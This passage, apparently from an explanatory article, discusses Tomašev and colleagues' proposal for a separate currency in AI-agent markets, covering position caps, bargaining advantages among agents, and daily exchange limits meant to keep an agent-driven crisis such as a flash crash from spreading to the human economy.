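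A special currency would meet several of the requirements for a cap, because its operator could count each agent's balance and would know the total supply, as the Treasury knows how many notes it is selling. If the operator issued 1 million credits, a cap of 1 percent would be 10,000 credits. But the operator would still have to find out who owned each agent. If agents could make the same deals elsewhere in dollars, they could also avoid the cap, as Amaranth avoided NYMEX's orders by moving to ICE.

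Equal budgets would not give agents equal power. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. An agent that negotiates thousands of times a day can turn a small advantage into a large one without holding much at once.

Their main concern is how easily a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. A separate currency could slow the spread if the operator controlled how fast agents exchanged it for ordinary money. Suppose a hundred agents hold all 1 million credits and try to exchange them at once. A market-wide limit of 20,000 credits a day would let them exchange only 2 percent on the first day. Because the limit applies to the agents' combined sales, it works even if their correlation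 is 1.

The limit would also trap people who need their money for ordinary reasons. Agents that expected a crisis would have a reason to leave early, so the limit could cause the rush it was meant to contain. Tomašev and colleagues offer these markets as a design to explore and don't test how agents would respond to such a limit.
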